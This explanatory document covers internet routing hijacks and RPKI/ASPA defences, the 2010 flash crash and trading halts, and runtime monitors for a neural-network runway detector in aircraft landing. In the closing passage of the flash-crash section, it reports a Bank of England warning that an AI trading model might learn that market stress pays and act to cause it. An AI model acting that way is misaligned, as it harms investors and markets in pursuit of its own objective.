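At 20:51 a second copy of Pakistan Telecom's number appeared in the false path. RIPE NCC's own network had been using a false path that listed three other networks (12859, 3491, 17557). The extra number made it longer than the path to YouTube, which also listed three (3356, 3549, 36561), and RIPE NCC's network switched to the YouTube path a minute later. PCCW withdrew the false routes at 21:01, two hours and 14 minutes after the start. RIPE NCC cautions that its data record routes rather than traffic, so they cannot show how many sites lost access to YouTube.

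### Signed statements of origin

The usual fix is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of certificates that follows how registries allocate addresses. *Securing Indonesia’s Internet* (2025), from APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes its two parts. The holder of an address block signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which specifies which AS may originate the block. Other networks then check the announcements they receive against these ROAs, a step called route origin validation.

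A statement can also set a maximum length, the most specific block that the named AS may announce. The router's check then has three possible results:

- **Unknown** (or "not found"): no signed statement covers the announced block.
- **Valid**: at least one statement that covers the block names the announced origin and allows a block that specific.
- **Invalid**: statements cover the block, but none of them matches both the origin and the length.

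If this system had existed in 2008 and YouTube had signed a statement for 208.65.152.0/22, the result would have depended on the statement's maximum length. The last row shows an attack that did not happen in 2008, in which somebody else announces the /24 but puts YouTube's number at the end of the path.

| Announcement | No statement | Limit of /22 | Limit of /24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's /22 | unknown | valid | valid |
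| Pakistan Telecom's /24 | unknown | invalid | invalid |
| YouTube's own /24 | unknown | invalid | valid |
| YouTube's two /25s | unknown | invalid | invalid |
| A forged /24 with YouTube as origin | unknown | invalid | valid |

Pakistan Telecom's announcement is invalid under either limit because AS17557 is the wrong origin. If PCCW had rejected invalid routes, the block would have stayed in Pakistan. Even if it hadn't, each of its neighbours could have dropped the route. But a tight limit would also have made YouTube's emergency announcements invalid until YouTube signed new statements.

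In June 2026, India's government ordered a temporary block on the messaging app Telegram over exam fraud. The carrier Rcom (AS18101) announced Telegram's addresses to capture and discard the traffic, and Kentik (2026), a network monitoring company, found that the route had leaked abroad, as one had in 2008. Telegram failed for some users in several countries. According to OONI, which measures internet censorship, the damage was limited because many international carriers rejected the invalid routes.

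APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) describes an incident in which about 4,650 false routes, 0.5% of the IPv4 total, went unnoticed in many parts of the internet. The author could study them because his own network deliberately accepts invalid routes.

### A false path with a true origin

The check compares the origin in the path with the signed statement, but nothing proves that the origin sent the announcement. In August 2026 an attacker used this gap against Softaculous, a company whose product Virtualizor manages virtual machines. Its update server was at the German hosting company Hetzner (AS24940), which normally announced the surrounding address block, 162.55.0.0/16.

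At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a route for 162.55.80.0/24 appeared with a path ending in "6204 62390 24940". *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (Madory, 2026) concluded that it probably came from the second-to-last network, NexonHost (AS62390), after someone broke in or a customer exploited weak security. The attacker had added Hetzner's number, 24940, to the end of the path. Hetzner's signed statement allowed any prefix length from /16 to /24, so the route was valid. It was also more specific than Hetzner's own route, so routers preferred it wherever it spread.

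The attacker then used the false route to deceive Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues web certificates automatically. Let's Encrypt confirms that an applicant controls a domain by contacting the domain's server from several places on the internet, so that a local diversion produces conflicting results. But the false /24 had no competing route and reached most of the internet, so enough of the checks reached the attacker's machine for the validation to succeed. The separate checks failed together because they shared a weakness, as Ariane 5's two navigation units did.

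With a genuine certificate, the attacker could pose as the update server without triggering a warning. Softaculous' *Security Incident* (2026) reports that a handful of servers received a malicious Virtualizor update. The company can't list them all, because requests that went to the attacker never reached its logs. In public routing data, the false route reached 74% of 368 monitored networks at its peak, but it kept disappearing and returning, so its average reach over the 33 hours was about 28%.

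Hetzner ended the first wave on the morning of 29 August, after almost 12 hours, by announcing the /24 itself. It withdrew that route the same afternoon, but the false one returned within six hours, so Hetzner had to announce the /24 again.

Madory argues that a signed statement with a limit of /16 would have greatly reduced the spread, because the forged /24 would have been invalid. The attacker could still have forged the /16, but that route would have competed with Hetzner's own, and Let's Encrypt would probably have received conflicting answers. A strict limit would also have made Hetzner's emergency /24 invalid, as the network company Everywan objects, but Hetzner could have signed a new statement before announcing that block. The delay would probably have been short compared with the 12 hours Hetzner took to respond.

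Monitoring has to cover the whole path as well as the origin. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) traced a series of false announcements by two networks. From 10 June to 7 July, the networks claimed to be the origin of 13 address blocks inside three Chinese carriers. No signed statement covered any of those blocks. From 19 July, they left the true origins in place and inserted one of their own numbers, AS402425, into the path as if it were the carriers' provider. BGPKIT at first searched only for false origins and concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July, but a search of whole paths showed that it had continued until 14 October.

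### Checking the path

Engineers have proposed two main ways to check the rest of the path. In BGPsec, each network signs the route together with the number of the network that will receive it next. The August attacker would have needed Hetzner's signature on an announcement addressed to NexonHost. However, BGPsec protects a route only if every network along the path signs it.

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) requires less. Each network signs a list of its providers, which are the networks that carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Routers elsewhere compare a route's path with the list. When a route arrives from a customer, every earlier step should also have gone from a customer to its provider. If Hetzner had published a list without NexonHost, a router that received the August route from a customer could have detected that the last step was false.

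ASPA leaves the path itself unsigned, as Snijders (2022) noted in *Yet another BGP hijacking towards AS16509*, so an attacker can still forge it. For example, the attacker could insert one of Hetzner's real providers between NexonHost and Hetzner. The step next to Hetzner would then look correct, and only that provider's own list could expose the false link to NexonHost.

ASPA's advantage is that it can catch mistakes that BGPsec's signatures would miss. If a company with two providers accidentally passed one provider's routes to the other, it would sign them correctly under BGPsec, since it really did pass them on. ASPA can detect the mistake because the path goes down from a provider to a customer and then up to another provider, which should not happen. The Internet Society's *Unpacking the First Route Leak Prevented by ASPA* describes a route of this kind that passed the origin check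 but failed the ASPA check. Snijders described BGPsec and ASPA as complementary in a post to NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators.

### Slow adoption

Davies and Doria record that a working group had been struggling since early 2002 to agree on security requirements for BGP. Another group was developing certificates between 2006 and 2008, and when the YouTube incident occurred, RIPE NCC's members were still discussing whether to introduce them. Madory (2024) reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that signed statements covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time that year.

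Coverage has grown quickly since then. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports worldwide figures of 60.3% valid, 37.7% unknown and 2.0% invalid, with coverage up about six percentage points in a year. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites figures from the carrier Hurricane Electric showing that statements covered 67.43% of announced blocks by 29 June 2026. Part of the increase came from China, where the national registry began signing statements for the large carriers in April. Kentik found that the country's coverage rose from 4% to 81%.

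Checking is harder to measure than signing, since a network's decision to drop a route leaves no public record. Everywan's *RPKI won't stop your route being hijacked* cites August 2026 data from the internet company Cloudflare showing about 15,300 invalid routes still in circulation, roughly 1% of the total. Sparkle, one of the largest international carriers, began rejecting invalid routes only in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*, although Snijders wrote in 2022 that all major international carriers already filtered out false origins.

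Path checking is at a much earlier stage. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found ASPA records for about 0.5% of autonomous systems.

One reason for the delay is that signing and checking depend on each other. According to APNIC's account of Indonesia, a signed statement gives little protection unless other networks check it, and checking achieves nothing for a block without a statement. If 20% of address holders sign and 20% of networks check, independently of each other, a given network is protected against a false route for a given block in only 4% of cases. If both rates are 70%, it is protected in 49% of cases. The first operators to join therefore do all the required work for little benefit. This calculation understates the benefit of checking by a large carrier, because when the carrier drops a false route, it also protects the networks that would have received the route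 from it.

The benefits of rejecting bad routes also go largely to other people. PCCW could have prevented the 2008 incident, but YouTube and its viewers suffered most of the harm. A carrier that starts rejecting invalid routes may cut its own customers off from a site whose owner made a mistake in a signed statement.

No authority could order every network to change on the same day, and Little had already called a coordinated change impractical in 1989. The "unknown" class makes gradual adoption possible, because routers can keep accepting routes without statements. If they had rejected those routes from the start, most of the internet would have become unreachable. But accepting them also leaves unsigned blocks as exposed as YouTube's was. LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, names this practice as one reason false routes spread widely in a 2025 hijack. The attacker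 had obtained service from a provider that failed to verify the customer's corporate identity.

### The registry as a point of failure

Little's requirements stated that routing should not depend on a centralised store of data, and critics of certificates object to them on similar grounds. Before RPKI, no single organisation could make a network unreachable by changing a file. Now a registry that loses its data, makes an error or obeys a government order could affect routing in many countries.

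ARIN, the registry for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, is an example of this concentration. In early 2026, it hosted the certificates of 98% of the 8,403 organisations registered there for the service. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) found that some of the ways organisations publish their statements could make parts of the data unavailable.

The usual reply is that missing data does not stop a route from being accepted. If every statement for an address block disappears, its routes become unknown, but most networks still accept unknown routes, so routing works as it did before the repair. Each network also decides for itself how to use the results of the check, so the registry does not control the routers. An organisation that doesn't want a registry to hold its keys can run its own certificate system, but it needs the staff and equipment to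 keep that system available.

This reply works when all the data is missing, but not when some of it is wrong. According to Kentik, an error in a signed statement for North Korea's four /24 blocks caused a national outage. The error made the correct routes invalid, so networks that checked routes rejected them, as they were supposed to.

Losing only some of the signed statements can have the same effect. Suppose a provider has signed a statement for its /16, and a second statement allows a customer with its own AS number to announce a /24 inside it. If only the second statement disappears, the provider's statement still covers the customer's block but lists a different origin AS. The customer's route is then invalid, although nobody has made a false announcement.

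## The 2010 flash crash: trading programs that read one another's activity

An exchange's computer keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and matches the offers with one another. A trading program reads the order book and the record of recent trades, then sends its own orders. It has to use prices and volumes to infer how many buyers there are and what they think a share is worth, and those prices and volumes come largely from other programs making the same kind of inference.

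The exchange guarantees that the recorded trades took place, but not that a program interprets them correctly. High volume usually means that many people want to trade, so a seller can sell a large holding without pushing the price down much. Traders call this liquidity. It is hard to measure directly, so programs often use volume as a substitute.

According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes on 6 May 2010 and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen, with no news to explain either movement.

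### The sale

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released a joint report on the crash on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). According to the report, the crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and one contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

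*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's account. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Aldrich and colleagues name the seller as Waddell & Reed. The group used a program that placed orders with a target of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

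High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the E-mini contracts, as did long-term investors. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago to the stock exchanges.

The high-frequency traders keep their holdings small, so they soon began to sell as well. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which the joint report compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. A second later, there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. By then the fund group's program had sold about 35,000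 contracts.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its earlier level. The program kept selling during the recovery and completed the sale in about 20 minutes.

Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had started to rise. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 a minute later. Prices as low as a cent came from stub quotes, placeholder offers that dealers never expected anyone to accept but entered because they had to quote some price. Once the genuine offers had gone, the exchanges' computers matched sellers with the placeholders.

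### How a seller can drive its own target

The program read a figure that its own sales helped to produce. Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and that each contract it sells changes hands *m* times within the minute: once when the program sells it, and again each time one fast trader passes it to another. If *S* is the number of contracts the program sells in a minute and *V* is the total volume, then

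*V* = 10,000 + *m* × *S*,

and in the next minute the program sells 0.09 × *V*. In the first minute it sells 900 contracts, 9% of the 10,000 that others traded before it started. What happens next depends on *m*.

| Minute | Sales if *m* = 1 | Sales if *m* = 6 | Sales if *m* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
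| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |

If nobody passes the contracts on, the program's own trades raise its selling rate by less than a tenth. If each contract changes hands six times, the rate levels off at about 1,957 contracts a minute, more than twice the starting rate. Above about eleven changes of hands (1 divided by 0.09), the rate grows without limit. The number of people who want to own the contracts is the same in every case.

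In the conference slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle (2014) argues that hot-potato trading did speed up the 9% program. But he puts the whole sale at only about 1.5% of that day's volume, so most of the volume the program measured came from other people's trades. Volume on 6 May was more than double the average of the previous three days, so the program would have sold faster than usual even without any effect from its own orders.

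On the previous three days, E-mini volume averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that rate, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken roughly two hours and twenty minutes to finish. Instead, it sold 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. The same fund group had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that factored in price and time as well as volume. According to the joint report, the first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours.

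The 9% rule was based on the assumption that volume over the last minute showed how much the market could absorb in the next. During the hot-potato trading, volume was far higher than the amount being absorbed. Nine per cent of the 27,000 contracts traded is 2,430, about twelve times the number that the fast traders had added to their holdings. The joint report concluded that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity.

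No component had to malfunction for this to happen. The program met its target, the exchange reported the volume correctly, and the fast traders kept their holdings within their usual limits. Unlike in the Ariane 5 case, where the environment had changed before the navigation software started running, the trading programs changed the environment while they were relying on it.

### What the fast traders did

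Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identify the buying and selling accounts in every E-mini trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Accounts that bought and sold throughout 3 to 5 May without building up large holdings counted as intermediaries, and the 16 most active of these as High Frequency Traders. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price, and compared the three ordinary days with the crash.

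The study found no significant change in this relationship for the High Frequency Traders while the price was falling, but it did find a change for the other intermediaries, whom it calls Market Makers. The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. During the fall, investors who were reducing their positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors who were building up theirs bought. This was several times what the two groups of intermediaries would hold, so the price had to drop to persuade others to buy.

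On the ordinary days, High Frequency Traders made 34% of the purchases in which the buyer accepted a seller's standing offer, but their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts sold before the best offer rose. They were taking the last offers at the old price just before it went up. The pattern was similar on 6 May.

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), an early version of the same study, had concluded that the fast traders seemed to have made the fall worse. The later finding does not rule this out, because a trading rule that does little harm on a normal day can add to a fall when few buyers remain. It does make it less likely that the crash began with fast programs switching to unusual behaviour, although failing to detect a change does not prove there was none. The records also contain only completed trades, so they cannot show which firms withdrew their offers.

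### Competing explanations

The joint report's emphasis on the large seller drew wide criticism, and CME contested it (Fortune, 2016). The joint report based part of its account on the first version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, so their study is not fully independent support.

Aldrich and colleagues bought data from the exchanges and examined the whole order book millisecond by millisecond, including offers that nobody accepted. They found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They also built a simulation with two high-frequency traders and a third participant representing everyone else, in which large sell orders could produce a flash crash. The simulation shows that the explanation is possible, but other mechanisms might produce the same price curve.

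Another explanation, which Menkveld and Yueshen give in *The Flash Crash*, is that arbitrage broke down between the markets where investors trade the same shares or close substitutes for them. A seller in one market could then reach only the buyers in that market, and the price there had to fall further to attract them. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that at one point E-mini sellers were asking over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. He estimates that the large seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading in these conditions.

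Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". They estimate that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, more than two minutes after the steep fall began, so the breakdown may have deepened the fall but is less convincing as its trigger.

The link between the two markets failed in a second way. Programs on the Nasdaq exchange normally adjusted their SPY orders 7 or 8 milliseconds after the E-mini price changed in Chicago. Aldrich and colleagues found that this response continued up to the five-second pause, then disappeared until about 2:55. Either heavy traffic had disrupted the messages, or firms had noticed that the Chicago price had become less useful and had chosen to stop acting on it. The order data are not enough to tell which happened.

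The third explanation involves deliberate deception. Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from London, used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders with the market so that almost nobody could accept them. Sarao intended to cancel them, a practice called spoofing. Anyone who read the order book saw far more willing sellers than there were.

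According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program modified its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell. Sarao admitted in a settlement that he had contributed to the imbalance in the order book, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020. Prosecutors had asked her to spare him more time in prison because he had helped them identify other cheats.

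Sarao's admission of deception doesn't show how much his orders moved the price. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues tested the effect of such orders on 34 trading days. Adding 2,400 contracts at Sarao's typical distance from the best price was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent, and the E-mini lost about 500 basis points before the pause. The researchers concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash. But they allowed that some programs might have detected imbalances deep in the order book and left the market in response. An average taken mostly from calmer days could miss such an effect.

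The detailed records therefore suggest that the large sale in an already weak market was the main cause, that the loss of arbitrage probably made the crash worse, and that spoofing contributed little, if anything. They can't show that the sale was necessary for the crash, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without it and the firms' trading rules are not public.

### Trading halts as detectors

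CME's Stop Logic, the safeguard that paused the E-mini, acts as a runtime monitor that can intervene. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Before Stop Logic lets a chain of these orders go through, it checks whether they would move the price by more than a fixed amount, which was 6 index points for the E-mini, or about half a per cent. If they would, it pauses trading. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then finds a new starting price by auction.

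This check detects a loss of liquidity only through its effect on price. By the time it triggered, more than 99% of the morning's offers to buy were gone. A monitor that compared trading volume with the offers left in the order book might have shown earlier that the assumption behind the 9% rule was failing. Yueshen suggests watching for price differences between trading venues, which he thinks might give three to ten minutes' warning. He derived this signal from past crashes, so it would need testing on ordinary days to find out how often it gives false alarms.

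Many people credit the pause with the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues are more cautious, because the normal link between Chicago and Nasdaq was missing for almost ten minutes after the pause. They also found that reports of SPY trades arrived later and later as prices fell, and that the recovery began soon after the data feed started to label these reports as delayed. They describe this observation as preliminary.

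After the crash, regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes Limit Up-Limit Down, the version the agency approved in 2012. This version prevents trades outside a price band, which extends a set percentage above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole market after a large fall in the S&P 500.

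On the morning of 24 August 2015, as share prices fell around the world over fears about China's economy, the new mechanism halted trading 1,278 times. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Sources differ on the exact proportion. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 halts to 327 exchange-traded products, whereas Markets Media reported an estimate, cited by an SEC commissioner, that ETFs accounted for about 85% of the day's halts.

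An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, which requires current prices for both. That morning, safeguards against a collapse kept nearly half of the securities that ETFs held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many dealers stopped arbitraging because they lacked those prices. ETF prices then fell away from the value of the shares, and the halts began.

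The delayed openings cannot be the whole explanation. The largest fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index also had extreme price swings, and it held only shares listed on Nasdaq, where the New York exchange's opening procedure does not apply. In the SEC paper *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that the pauses came from a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal of offers to buy and sell. The 2010 crash also combined high volume with low liquidity.

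Hedge Fund Alpha explains that the designers of the halt mechanism had in mind trouble in a single security, such as a mistyped order or sudden news, and did not necessarily expect hundreds of securities to pause at once. If the rest of the market is calm, traders can use other securities' prices to work out what a paused share is worth, but when hundreds pause together, each pause removes a price that traders need to value the others.

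These halts were false alarms only in a limited sense, since prices really had left their bands and many were badly wrong. But a halt was supposed to indicate a problem with one particular security, and that morning it mostly indicated strain across the whole market. Wider bands would have produced fewer halts but let more bad trades through on other days. Because real breakdowns are rare, even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms.

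It is also hard to tell how much harm the halts did. An SEC document describes tests by the consultancy Cornerstone, which found that liquidity worsened around these limit events about as much as it did during other large price movements. Either liquidity would have fallen anyway, or traders had withdrawn because they expected a halt.

### Trading rules that nobody wrote

The large seller's rule in 2010 can be stated in one sentence, so it is easy to see that it had no price limit. A program that learns its strategy from data may have no rule that can be stated and checked this way. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The committee also raised the possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable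 and act to make it more likely. Both warnings concerned future risks. The first risk could arise without any contact between the programs, because firms that train similar models on similar data could all sell on the same signal.

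## A landing system that relies on a neural network to find the runway

A neural network that finds runways in camera images also follows rules that nobody wrote. Engineers collect thousands of images with the runway marked, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters until its output closely matches the markings. In a vision-based landing system, a camera on the aircraft takes an image, the network draws a box around the runway, and guidance software relies on the box's location in the image to calculate the aircraft's position.

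The network gives each box a confidence score, and the system uses only boxes that score above a threshold. This offers limited protection, because the network performs the same calculation on any grid of pixels, including an image of a motorway or a cloud. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that deep networks are often excessively confident when they are wrong. The guidance software receives a box in the same format whether the network is right or wrong.

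The software's assumption φ is that the image is of a kind on which the network's box is accurate. Ariane 5 lacked a declaration of limits that might have needed only one line giving a range of numbers, but nobody can write such a line for an image with a million pixels.

### Stating where a system should work

Engineers of automated cars were the first to use the operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes the definition by the vehicle standards body SAE, which covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road and traffic features that must be present or absent. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has adapted the idea to any component that uses machine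 learning.

The standard ISO 34503 sorts a car's operating conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environment (such as rain, wind and fog) and dynamic elements. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns a list of such conditions into a file that a computer can check. Its template makes the writer choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic and rejects any lane width outside 2.7 to 3.2 metres.

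They also distinguish restrictive from permissive specifications. A restrictive one includes only the conditions it lists, while a permissive one includes everything it does not exclude. The choice matters most for conditions nobody thought of, which only a permissive specification includes.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance decide which conditions belong on the list by starting from a hazard. In their example, a car that parks itself might hit a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They trace the events that could lead to the collision, find the conditions behind each event, and give those conditions numerical limits. Fog, for instance, has five grades, from visibility of at least 1,610 metres down to less than 60 metres.

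A program then refines the limits using simulated drives. Some of the resulting rules look odd. With the sun low and the same limit on fog, two rules place the car inside its domain when vehicle lighting is 60.48 lux or less and outside it when the lighting is brighter. An engineer would want to know why brighter lighting takes the car out of its domain before adopting either rule.

For runway detection, Dario and colleagues use a domain with four conditions:

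- The runway has distinctive markings.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
- It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

To be within the approach cone, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway along its track, descending at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its roll, pitch and yaw must also stay within set limits.

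These conditions describe the flight, but the network receives only pixels, so a domain defined by distance and weather does not determine which images the network can handle. Dario and colleagues add that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions and have to let a model learn from examples.

### The world, the domain and the training data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws three nested regions. The largest contains everything the system could encounter in the world. The second is the stated domain, and the smallest is the region the model has learned to cover from its training data. This last region has holes where the model failed to learn something despite the data.

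Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, though the model may not cover it. A landing system has the same gap. A clear midday approach to a marked runway surrounded by pale sand would meet all four conditions but be unfamiliar to a network trained only on runways with grass beside them. An input that differs in this way from a model's training data is called out-of-distribution.

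In practice the regions may overlap without either containing the other. Dario and colleagues took their images from LARD, a dataset for runway detection research. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, about 64%, fell inside the approach cone. Training a network on all of them would have covered many conditions in which nobody intended to use it.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs gives only indirect evidence of errors. A network may place the box correctly at the sandy airport and still misplace it at an airport much like those it trained on.

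Inputs can become unfamiliar in several ways. Hodge and colleagues use the term "covariate shift" when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a model trained on daytime images has to work at night. In a concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. A change of purpose can have a similar effect, as in their example of a cleaning robot and a medicine-delivery robot that encounter different things in the same hospital.

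### Drawing the boundary from data

Experts struggle to write a complete domain, so some researchers try to derive it from records of past operation. The simplest method treats each record as a point, with one coordinate for each measured quantity, and finds the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. But this shape also includes any gap in the middle, such as a combination of speed and altitude that no aircraft flew.

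Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead give each recorded point a zone of influence that fades with distance. A new condition *x* gets a score from every recorded point, close to 1 if the point is near and close to 0 if it is far away. The combined score is

*a*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *a*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *a*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ(*x*)),

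and *x* belongs to the domain if *a*(*x*) reaches a threshold. Using their bell-shaped function, a recorded point one width away contributes about 0.61. Two such points give 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85, while a single point three widths away gives only 0.01. To set the threshold, they hold back some of the records and choose a value that would wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of them.

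They tested the method on two experimental systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by vertical and one by horizontal manoeuvres. The true domain of each system was known, so they could check the results. With a threshold set to exclude 10% of genuine records, more than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain. But it recognised only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either domain.

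In another test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's data and declared it out of bounds. The convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from that region, compared with 4.2% for their method. Their method's error rate fell to 0.55% when they also gave it examples of forbidden points.

A boundary drawn this way shows where data are plentiful rather than where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the domain includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes safe ones that nobody has recorded.

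A boundary also doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why this matters with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the program would be right 90.7% of the time.

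Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the list of conditions. The engineer states how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another, as temperature does on season. Software then fills in the joint probabilities, which testers can use to draw representative cases and calculate how many they need. The main example is an automatic train-driving system.

This approach also reveals changes of context that a boundary cannot show. Suppose a runway detector is right on 99% of midday images and 80% of images taken near sunset, and both kinds are inside its domain. If 10% of landings happen near sunset and the rest at midday, its overall accuracy is about 97%. If a new airline timetable raises the sunset share to 60%, accuracy drops to about 88%, although every landing still meets the stated conditions.

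### Where a monitor can look

A runtime monitor for the network can check the flight conditions, the image or the network itself. Dario and colleagues run their monitors in that order, so an image must pass two checks before it reaches the network and one afterwards.

**The domain monitor** checks whether the stated conditions hold. It uses other sensors, such as satellite positioning for the aircraft's location and motion sensors for its attitude, and compares each value with the permitted range. These checks are ordinary rules, so engineers can inspect and verify them. In the runway study, the monitor checked only the approach cone because the image records contained no information about weather or lighting.

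**The input monitor** looks for out-of-distribution images without using the network. The version in the study measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. Before use, the researchers measure these properties in every training image, fit a statistical curve to each property's values, and mark the values at the ends of the curve as extreme. During a landing, the monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties is extreme.

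**The error monitor** checks for signs that the network has made a mistake. The researchers run the network on the training images and record the numbers in its last internal layer each time it correctly finds a runway. They group these records and draw a box around each group, bounded by the highest and lowest value of each number. The monitor rejects any new detection whose numbers fall outside every box. Other error monitors use the confidence score, compare the outputs of several networks, or check for inconsistencies, such as a runway that disappears in one frame and returns in the next.

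An error monitor can use information that is unavailable before the network runs, but it depends on the system it is checking. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between detectors built into a model and separate algorithms around it. Built-in detectors are efficient because they need only one algorithm, but their performance is closely tied to the model's. A disturbance that causes the network to make errors may therefore also disable the monitor.

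### Testing the monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues removed the images taken from outside the approach cone, then trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways to tune it. They kept all images of a runway in the same group because those images are very similar, and splitting them between groups would have made the network look better than it was. The main test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways, including some taken from outside the cone.

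All the images were synthetic, generated with Google Earth Studio. LARD also contains real landing footage, but the researchers left it out because the network had been trained only on synthetic images. The results therefore don't show how well the network would handle images from a real camera, which a landing system would have to do on its first flight.

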